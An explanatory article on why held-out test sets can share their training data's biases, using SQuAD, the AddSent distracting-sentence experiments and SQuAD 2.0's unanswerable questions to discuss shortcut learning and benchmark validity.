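# Held-out test sets that share the biases of their training data: the SQuAD findings and what they imply for benchmark validity

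## What a held-out score measures

A held-out test set consists of examples that researchers exclude from a machine-learning model's training and use only to measure the trained model. They usually treat the model's score on these examples as evidence that it has learned something general rather than merely memorised its training examples.

A held-out score measures a model's performance on new data, but that data usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so the collection's quirks appear in both. If many of its questions can be answered with a trick that has little to do with reading, a model can learn the trick in training, use it again in the test, and score well. Much of the argument about this problem concerns the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a large set of reading-comprehension questions released in 2016.

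### How researchers split a dataset

In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Potts describes the standard way to evaluate a system. Developers create a dataset by a single process and then divide it into training and test sets that do not overlap, so both sets come from the same process. They develop the system on the training set and score it on the test set only after all development is over. They report that score as an estimate of how well the system generalises.

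To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They cut these articles into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a development set and 10% to a test set.

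A learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. Developers use the development set for decisions the algorithm does not make, such as which of two designs to keep. SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version, added unanswerable questions, for which the passage states no answer and the model should abstain. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) set each model's threshold for abstaining to the value that scored best on the development set. Such a threshold may suit the development set better than it suits new questions, so developers also need a test set that played no part in choosing it. The organisers of SQuAD kept the original test questions private and required developers to upload their programs to a shared platform. This later allowed Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, to run more than a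 hundred of those programs on new questions.

The first SQuAD results show why researchers hold data back from training. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with 180 million features. It scored 91.7 out of 100 for word overlap on the questions it had trained on and 51.0 on the development set.

SQuAD splits its data by article, not by question. Questions about the same paragraph share its names and facts. If the split had scattered them, a model could have seen the paragraph in training, and the test score would have measured performance on passages the model already knew. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example from brain recordings, where 600 snippets from 30 people are still only 30 independent units if the model has to work on new people, so every snippet from one person must stay on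 the same side of the split. Its rule is to hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use. SQuAD's test articles are new to the model, but the website, the writing instructions and the pool of workers are the same as in training.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

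F1 compares the predicted answer with the reference answer as bags of words, ignoring word order. Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

One SQuAD passage contains the phrase "the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940". Suppose a question asks for the name of the law, the reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", and a model returns "Eagle Protection Act of 1940". The two answers share three words, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67, and exact match is zero.

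Questions in the development and test sets have several reference answers from different workers, and the scoring program keeps the best match. If a second worker had highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940", a prediction made up of five of those six words would have a precision of 5/5 and a recall of 5/6, for an F1 of 0.91. The test set score is the average over all questions. Some leniency is reasonable because people disagree about where an answer ends. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's test answers against the others', exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". For an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, abstaining earns full marks on both measures and any other response earns zero.

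Neither score depends on how the model arrived at its answer.

### Why the estimate is honest

A test score is an average over some thousands of items. Researchers want the expected score, which is the average over every item that the same process might have produced. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the test score is a sound estimate of the expected score. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. They must also be independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d."), and there must be enough of them. "Distribution" here means everything that shapes the data, including the source texts, the workers, their instructions and the filtering afterwards. Data from the same sources and procedure as the training data are called in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution.

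A random split comes close to meeting the i.i.d. condition because chance alone decides whether an article goes into the training set or the test set. By the law of large numbers, the average score on a large enough test set is then likely to be close to the model's expected score on the distribution the articles came from.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain that an ordinary model has no mechanism for sorting causal patterns from accidental ones. When the test items come from the training distribution, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test, so the score is a fair forecast whichever kind of pattern the model relies on. They give this as the reason to trust a held-out score, but it is also why the test doesn't expose a model's reliance on accidental patterns. *ReQA*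 (2019), which turned SQuAD into a test of retrieving answers from a large pool, concludes that claims that a model approaches human level become harder to interpret when the test and training data share a source, a pipeline and a pool of annotators.

### A shortcut that works nine times in ten

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the ability that the dataset's makers meant to test. Imagine a collection in which every question asks for a date, and a model that returns the first date in the passage without using the question at all. In the collected data this is right 90% of the time, because the workers tended to ask about the opening sentence. (A shortcut that comes from the habits or instructions of the people who wrote or labelled the data is called an annotation artifact.)

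The researchers split the collection at random and test the model on 1,000 held-out questions. Its expected score is 90%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. It gives the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 90%, that is plus or minus 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.6 with 10,000.

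If the model is then run on documents where the first date is the right one only 60% of the time, it scores 60%. The original test gave no sign of this drop. Its score of 90% is right for further questions from the same collection, but wrong for the other documents. A larger test from the same collection would only narrow the interval around 90%, and redrawing the split and averaging the scores would not help either. Baygin and colleagues make this point about splits along the wrong unit, where repetition reduces variation around an invalid target.

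A model that reads the passage and scores 88% everywhere would rank below one that doesn't and scores 90% on the benchmark but 60% on other documents. A developer who follows the leaderboard would then discard the model that is 28 points better on those other documents. Reversals this bad may be uncommon. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the evidence on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and concluded that the ranking of models mostly carries over to other image collections, even though the absolute scores fall a long way. They treat the step from a benchmark score to other datasets as one inference and the step from there to an ability such as "image classification" as another, each with its own conditions. The second inference concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

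The toy intervals are also too narrow for a dataset like SQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. On DROP, a reading test built the same way, Evan Miller found that accounting for this clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. At that ratio, the 0.6 above becomes 1.8.

### Three parts of a score difference

When a model does worse on a new test set than on the old one, Miller and colleagues split the difference into three parts, using an identity from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from the distribution $D$, and let $S'$ be the new test set, drawn from $D'$. The model's loss, $L$, is a measure of its error. $L_S$ is the loss on the test set $S$, and $L_D$ is the loss over the whole distribution $D$.

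$$L_S - L_{S'} = A + B + C$$

Here $A = L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap, $B = L_D - L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, and $C = L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is the generalization gap.

As algebra this is trivial, because the inner terms cancel. Its use is to keep the causes apart.

- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test set flatters the model because the model, or the people tuning it, have already adapted to those particular items.
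- The distribution gap is the change in the model's true error when the kind of data changes. Chance plays no part in it.
- The generalization gap is the luck of the draw in the new test set. With 10,000 items, Recht and colleagues put it at no more than about one point either way.

With scores instead of losses, every sign flips. Suppose the shortcut model scored 90.8% on its old test set and scores 59% on a new one drawn from the other documents. The 31.8-point drop is the sum of 0.8 points between the old test score and the model's true accuracy of 90% on the old kind of document, 30 points between that and its true accuracy of 60% on the other documents, and 1 point between that and the new test score. The 0.8 points need not come from adaptation, since sampling error in the old test set could also produce them.

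Outside a toy example, nobody knows the true values, and nobody can separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many models from about a decade of research. They rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Each point of progress on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones. This suggests that the distribution gap caused the drop, even though the researchers had tried hard not to create one.

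A distribution gap does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the new items may be harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Human scores on both test sets help to separate the two explanations. Miller and colleagues collected human scores when they measured the gaps between SQuAD and new test sets of news, Reddit posts and product reviews.

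### Shared bias, test reuse and contamination

Critics often say that researchers "overfit to benchmarks". *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as one of the field's traditional complaints. The phrase covers problems that have different causes and need different checks.

Overfitting through test reuse happens when people score many models on one test set and keep the winners. If 100 teams guess at random on a yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, each can expect to score 50%. The luckiest will probably score about 54%, but can expect only 50% on new items. Statisticians have designed defences against this. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes one, in which analysts query the held-out data only through an algorithm whose output barely depends on any single record. In practice, the damage has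 been smaller than people feared. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than a hundred contests on the competition platform Kaggle and found little sign of such overfitting. The result "deeply surprised" Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of it on SQuAD.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in a model's training data. Reusing a test set, by contrast, exposes only scores, which gradually influence the model through developers' decisions. In both cases the test is no longer independent of the model, and Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of the adaptivity gap. Contamination is a much bigger worry for language models trained on large parts of the web than it was for the early SQuAD systems.

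A test set can share the bias of its training data even when no test items have leaked and the test has not been reused. In the toy case, nobody trained on a test item, the researchers ran the test once, and all of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions held. Collecting new questions by the original procedure helps tell these problems apart. A score inflated by reuse or contamination should fall, but the shortcut model will get 90% again, because the same workers under the same instructions will keep asking about the opening sentence. To expose the shortcut, a researcher has to use a different kind of data that breaks this pattern. If the workers who wrote the new questions had the same habit, the score would not drop.

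## Matching rules and distracting sentences on the first SQuAD

The workers who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the text containing the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed each worker one paragraph of a Wikipedia article at a time, suggested spending about four minutes on it, and paid $9 an hour. Workers highlighted the answers in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words. In SQuAD 1.1, the 2016 version, every question has an answer, so a model only has to choose the best span. Models did not have to decide whether the paragraph answered the question until SQuAD 2.0.

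The researchers expected workers to copy, so they told them to use their own words, repeated the reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copy and paste. This partly worked. All 192 questions they labelled by hand differed in some way from the sentence containing the answer, 33.3% by a synonym and 64.1% in sentence structure. But only 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences or trace a pronoun back to an earlier sentence. Usually one sentence was enough, and even the logistic regression that scored only 51.0 F1 picked the right one 79.3% of the time.

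That model also did much better on some kinds of answer than on others. It scored 72.1 F1 when the answer was a date and 34.3 when it was a clause, while people scored 93.9 and 84.5 on the same two types. Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates, since a paragraph usually contains only a few dates. Once a model has identified that the answer is a date, and roughly which sentence contains it, few candidates remain.

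### The matching rule

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) formulated a rule they called context/type matching. Under this rule, the answer is a span that has the type the question asks for and is near words from the question.

Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in many palaces and churches, then later lists three of them with dates in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader connects the two statements and infers that the dates are the years of building. The rule can find the answer without this inference, because "when" signals that the answer is a time and one of the three in the passage is right next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

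They built two systems around the rule. The first is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and applies the rule almost literally. It gives every span of up to ten words a type score, based on how well the span and its neighbouring words fit the question's opening, such as "who" or "what year". It then adds a context score, based on how many question words, or similar words, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. The model answers with the span that has the highest total.

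The second system, FastQA, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a passage word by word and carries information from each word to the next. FastQA does this in both directions. Each passage word comes with two extra numbers. The first marks whether the word occurs in the question. The second is a softer version of the same measure that gives credit for related words and more weight to rare ones. FastQA omits the elaborate "interaction layer" that the leading systems of the day used to compare the question and the passage word by word. A variant called FastQAExt adds one back. The scores below are for single systems on the SQuAD test set at the end of December 2016, except for the bag-of-words model, which ran only on the development set.

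| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| Bag-of-words model (development set) | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| Dynamic Coattention Networks | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| FastQA | 77.1 | 68.4 |
| BiDAF | 77.3 | 68.0 |
| r-net | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| FastQAExt | 78.9 | 70.8 |

FastQA came within a point of the best earlier system. Much of its score came from the crudest part of its design, which marks each passage word that also occurs in the question. Without the two extra numbers, the network scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding this mark raised the score to 71.8.

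Weissenborn and colleagues then looked at individual answers from FastQA. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and simply applying it accounted for 35 of 55 mistakes. They concluded that FastQA, and probably more complex competing models, had mostly learned the rule.

FastQA's correct answers are weak evidence for this. Someone who understood the passage would also choose answers of the right type near the question's words, because SQuAD's answers tend to be there. The bag-of-words model, which uses little besides the rule, scored about 20 points below FastQA, so FastQA must have learned something more, even if only a better sense of types and of where a span should end. The mistakes are better evidence, because in those cases the rule leads to a different answer from the one the passage supports. When asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, for example, FastQA chose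 the date of the record high, which the passage gave first. But the sample contains only 55 mistakes by one system, sorted by the people who built it. A proper test needs many passages in which the rule selects a span other than the correct one.

### How AddSent writes a distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) made such passages by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph, leaving the question and its answer unchanged. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

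1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest entry in a table of word vectors, where words that people use in similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. Here it is "Central Park".
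3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tries the surviving versions on the model, up to five of them, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

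If the first step finds nothing to change, or no sentence survives the last, the paragraph stays as it was.

The added sentence satisfies both halves of the matching rule because it contains a name, which the question asks for, surrounded by words from the question. It fails to answer the question only because it has "NBC" where the question has "ABC" and "foreign" where the question has "domestic".

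The test is valid only if the original answer stays correct, since otherwise a model would lose points for a defensible response. Researchers who do this with photographs add noise too faint for people to see, so the right label still applies. In text, changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang therefore relied on the altered words and the human filter to keep the original answer correct, then checked 100 of the sentences that had misled an ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies whose predictions are combined). Only one arguably answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical faults, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

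They also made a milder version, AddOneSent, which adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model. A harsher version, AddAny, doesn't require the added words to be grammatical. It searches for the ten-word string that lowers the model's score the most, which can take thousands of queries per question.

### What the sentences did to models and to people

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 random questions from the development set. The average score fell from 75.4 F1 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. They had used only four of the sixteen models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, while designing AddSent, so it wasn't simply tuned to the models it was tested on.

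AddAny brought those four models down to 6.7. This is the most dramatic figure in the paper but the least informative about reading, because the word strings mostly exploited quirks of the one trained network they were searched against. Strings that cut the single BiDAF model to 4.8 left the single Match-LSTM at 58.4, compared with 71.4 on ordinary questions. AddSent's sentences carried over much better because they exploited a weakness that the models shared. Those chosen against the single BiDAF model cut the same Match-LSTM to 32.7, not far above the 27.3 from sentences chosen against Match-LSTM itself.

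People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent, with each figure based on a majority vote among three crowdworkers. Much of the 13.1-point fall under AddSent occurs because it keeps the worst result out of as many as five. If a group of three readers gets a question wrong 8% of the time through carelessness alone, and five such groups read the same unaltered paragraph, at least one group will be wrong 34% of the time, provided their slips are independent. A trained model returns the same answer every time it gets the same paragraph, so repetition alone doesn't lower its score. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it involves a single sentence and a single group of readers. On it, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8.

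When one of the four main models went from right to wrong under AddSent, its new answer was inside the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Two further counts suggest that the models were matching words. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, against 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The successes also included more short questions, with 32.7% having eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of the failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question, which leaves plenty of others for a model to match in a long question but may leave almost none in a short one. The model tended to keep its answer when the real sentence matched the question more closely than the fake one did.

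These results come from models built in 2016 and 2017, which learned to read almost entirely from SQuAD. Bowman (2021) complains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that later papers cite them as if they described neural networks in general. By 2019, XLNet-Base, which was first trained on a large body of other text, scored 69 on AddSent and 89 on the ordinary questions. That 20-point loss is still large, but it is about half the loss of the best model Jia and Liang tested.

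### Training on the distracting sentences

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, trace the weakness partly to SQuAD. Most answers are in sentences structured much like the question, so training rarely penalises a model for choosing an answer because its sentence resembles the question. If so, the obvious fix is to add training examples in which the sentence that most resembles the question contains a wrong answer.

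Jia and Liang had already run the first three steps of AddSent on the training set, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

Jia and Liang then tested the retrained model on a slightly different adversary, AddSentMod. It used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person, and put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model trained without distracting sentences. Jia and Liang inferred that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

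This test has the same problem as the held-out test set. The AddSent test questions were new to the retrained model, but the same program had generated the distracting sentences for both training and testing, using the same position and the same 26 fake answers. Ignoring the last sentence therefore works throughout that collection, and the score of 70.4 could not show that the model would fail once the distracting sentence moved.

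AddSentMod changes two things, so it can't show which habit mattered more. Wang and Bansal tested the two changes separately on a stronger model derived from BiDAF. They also wrote a more varied training adversary, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distracting sentence at a random point and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type. The table gives F1 for each combination of training data and test.

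| Training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddSent, sentence at the start | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

Moving the distracting sentence to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by 27.6 points, and new fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so the model had mainly learned to rely on the sentence's position. The model trained on varied sentences scored about 77 wherever the sentence stood, so a network of this kind can learn to ignore such distractors when the training examples offer no easier shortcut. It is less clear how far this ability extends, because all of these tests build their sentences by altering the question and turning it into a statement. A model might learn to recognise sentences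 built this way without getting any better at reading.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to distinguish a gap in the training data from a limit of the model. They train a model on the original dataset, fine-tune it on a few of the difficult examples, and test it on both kinds. If it now does well on both, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself is probably the problem. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 of Jia and Liang's examples closed more than 60% of the performance gap but made it do 7% worse on ordinary SQuAD, which fits neither diagnosis. Liu and colleagues think it likely that the model had again learned where the distracting sentence goes, which hurts its performance on ordinary paragraphs because the last sentence may well contain the answer.

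### Whether unnatural sentences matter

No Wikipedia editor would write that an NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. One can object that such sentences show how a model could fail but give little evidence of how often it does.

The objection is right about the size of the effect. The 39-point fall under AddSent comes from sentences aimed at a known weakness, keeping the most damaging of several for each question, so it isn't an error rate for text that people actually read. Ordinary changes to a passage do far less damage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only cases in which the answer still appeared. None of the sixteen SQuAD-trained models they tested lost more than 1% of its F1 on SQuAD 1.1. These models were newer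 than Jia and Liang's, though, and most of the edits polished or extended the text, so they tested whether a model can cope with rewording, and only incidentally whether it can resist a rival answer. Real edits can also produce hard cases. On 234 questions where such edits had caused the SQuAD-trained models to fail, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, dropped from 93.2% to 85.9%.

When Miller and colleagues ran their collection of leaderboard models on AddSent and AddOneSent, each extra point of F1 on the ordinary test went with about 1.5 extra points on either one, so the progress of those years was not just better exploitation of the matching rule. The relationship was weaker than on four new test sets of ordinary questions, where a linear fit to the original SQuAD score explained 89% to 99% of the variation between models, compared with 73% under AddSent and 79% under AddOneSent.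 Two models with equal SQuAD scores may therefore differ a good deal in how easily they are distracted.

The strongest evidence against the objection is that distractors also occur naturally. The record high in the Fresno passage is a distractor in an unaltered SQuAD paragraph. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, found many more by giving a SQuAD-trained model several real paragraphs from the same article. The model processed each paragraph separately and returned the answer with the highest confidence. Its score began to fall once it had more than two paragraphs to choose from. When the question was who Warsz was, the model gave higher confidence to Maria Sklodowska-Curie, from a sentence about famous people born in Warsaw, than to the correct "nobleman". When the question was how many tree species are in the rainforest, it chose 1,160,000,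 an area in square miles. Both answers are of the right general type but come from the wrong sentence, and Clark and Gardner compare such errors to those Jia and Liang provoked.

Search engines often return passages of this kind to language models. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that placing a strongly distracting passage, whether retrieved or machine-written, beside the right one lowered seven models' accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

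Matching explains only part of the loss that Clark and Gardner saw. About 10% of the SQuAD questions they sampled make no sense without their own paragraph ("What was the first step in the reforms?"), and ordinary training doesn't make a model's confidence comparable across paragraphs. But they also suspected that a model trained only on paragraphs with an answer comes to rely on patterns that work only when there is one. Their best method addressed both training problems by including paragraphs that lacked the answer and training the model to score possible answers against each other across all the paragraphs of a document. The retrained model reached 72.4 F1 with fifteen paragraphs to choose from, and lost only about half a point on the ordinary SQuAD questions.

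## What Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang found in 2018

The 2018 paper *Know What You Don't Know* starts from the same suspicion that Clark and Gardner had about training only on answerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues proposed a common cause for two known weaknesses of SQuAD models, their use of the matching rule and their trouble with distracting sentences. SQuAD 1.1 guarantees that the answer is somewhere in the paragraph, so a model only has to choose the span that seems most related to the question and never has to check whether the text supports its answer.

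Suppose a paragraph mentions only one year and the question asks when a bridge opened. Because the paragraph is guaranteed to contain the answer, that year must be correct, and a model can return it without identifying which event it refers to.

Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote about the dataset as a whole, and the guarantee covers its test questions as well as its training questions. A model that checks the text and a model that doesn't will therefore get the same score on the bridge question.

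Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang call the guarantee "one root cause", which leaves room for others, and spend only a few sentences on it. Most of the six-page paper describes SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset without the guarantee. ACL 2018's *Best Papers* (2018), the prize list of a leading computational linguistics conference, includes the paper among the best short papers.

### Writing questions that have no answer

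A football question paired with a paragraph about geology is unanswerable, but a model can reject it just because the two share no words. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore set two requirements for unanswerable questions. The question must be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph must contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. For example, the question "What company was founded in 1992?" needs a paragraph that mentions some company. When both requirements are met, a model can't reject the question by comparing words or types, and the matching rule will lead it to a wrong answer.

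Earlier collections did not meet these requirements. In a 2017 dataset by Levy and colleagues, 65% of the unanswerable examples had no plausible answer. For NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, workers wrote questions from a summary without seeing the full article. Only 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable, and some of those had the wrong label.

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour to write new questions for the old SQuAD paragraphs. Each worker took a whole article and, for each paragraph, wrote up to five questions that it did not answer, highlighting a plausible wrong answer to each. The recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph, or about three hours for a 25-paragraph article.

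The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, and the instructions suggested editing one of them. In the worked example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" becomes "What is decentralization according to the local government?" The source paragraph mentions local government but doesn't say how it defines decentralization. The worker highlights the UN agency's definition as the plausible answer.

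One question uses the passage about the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Just before the Act, the passage mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, but doesn't name it. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act". This satisfies the matching rule because it names a legal measure and is close to the words "1937 treaty". To reject it, a reader has to notice that the treaty and the Act are different.

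Some workers misunderstood the task and gave up partway through an article. To remove their questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped everything by workers who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions, which they combined with the answerable ones from SQuAD 1.1. They kept the original split by article, but removed articles with no unanswerable questions from the development and test sets while keeping them in the training set.

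| Set | Questions | Unanswerable | Share unanswerable | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% | 442 (285 with unanswerable questions) |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% | 35 |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% | 28 |

The training and test sets otherwise match, but they do not have quite the same distribution because unanswerable questions are about one and a half times as common in the test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues suspect that this difference is why a model did slightly better when it used an abstention threshold tuned on the development set than when it simply gave its most probable response.

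To see what the workers had produced, Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 random unanswerable questions from the development set by hand.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | The passage reports that several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations. "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Antonym | The passage explains that the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread. "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
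| Different name, number or date | The passage gives a sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report. The question asks for the one in the fourth. | 21% |
| Conflict with the passage | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels. "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, then came back and held it until the war ended. "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
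| No answer implied, for other reasons | The passage reports that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

The last row describes an error in the data. A model that correctly answers one of these questions earns zero, because the question is labeled unanswerable and only an abstention gets credit. If the 7% rate holds for the whole test set, even a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points. The true rate may be higher. In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) asked three people to judge 100 of the workers' questions, and the average rating for unanswerability was 0.83 out of 1. If that means 17% are mislabeled, the loss would be about 8 points. But wrong labels lower human scores too, so they can't explain much of the gap between people and models.

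### Scores on SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three existing models that could abstain: BiDAF-No-Answer, a version of BiDAF modified to allow this; Clark and Gardner's DocQA; and DocQA with ELMo, which represents each word by numbers that depend on the sentence around it. The table gives the models' F1 scores beside published results for the corresponding models on SQuAD 1.1.

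| | SQuAD 1.1 test | SQuAD 2.0 test |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 48.9 |

The other rows should be compared with the bottom one, a program that abstains on every question. It scores 48.9% on the SQuAD 2.0 test because 4,332 of the questions are unanswerable. DocQA + ELMo scored only 17.4 points more than that, and 23.2 points less than people. DocQA's lead over BiDAF fell from 3.7 points on the old test to 0.2 on the new one.

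The two human scores are not quite comparable. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. For SQuAD 1.1, the score of 91.2 comes from one person per question (the 2016 paper gave 86.8), so it probably underestimates what a majority vote would score. People may therefore have found SQuAD 2.0 harder than the 1.7-point difference suggests.

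Models closed the gap within three years. On the official SQuAD leaderboard, a combination of models called IE-Net reached 93.2 F1 in June 2021.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked whether the planted answers misled the models. Of the answers each model gave to unanswerable questions in the development set, the share that exactly matched the worker's highlighted answer was 48.6% for BiDAF-No-Answer, 55.0% for DocQA and 54.9% for DocQA + ELMo.

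That is good evidence that the planted answers were tempting, but weaker evidence that the models were matching words and types, because people who wrongly answered an unanswerable question gave the planted answer 46.4% of the time. But under AddSent, people were much less likely than models to take their answer from the added sentence.

### Machine-made questions

Paying people to write 53,775 questions is expensive, so Rajpurkar and colleagues tested two methods of generating equally difficult ones automatically. The first, from Clark and Gardner, pairs a question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF, which measures shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The second, from Jia and Liang, swaps words in the question but leaves the paragraph unchanged, like the first step of AddSent.

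They trained the same three architectures from scratch on each kind of data. For a fair comparison, they generated unanswerable training questions only for the 285 articles where workers had also written some. Each test combined the answerable questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set with about as many unanswerable ones, so the tests differed only in where the unanswerable questions came from. The scores are F1.

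| Architecture | TF-IDF | Word swaps | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

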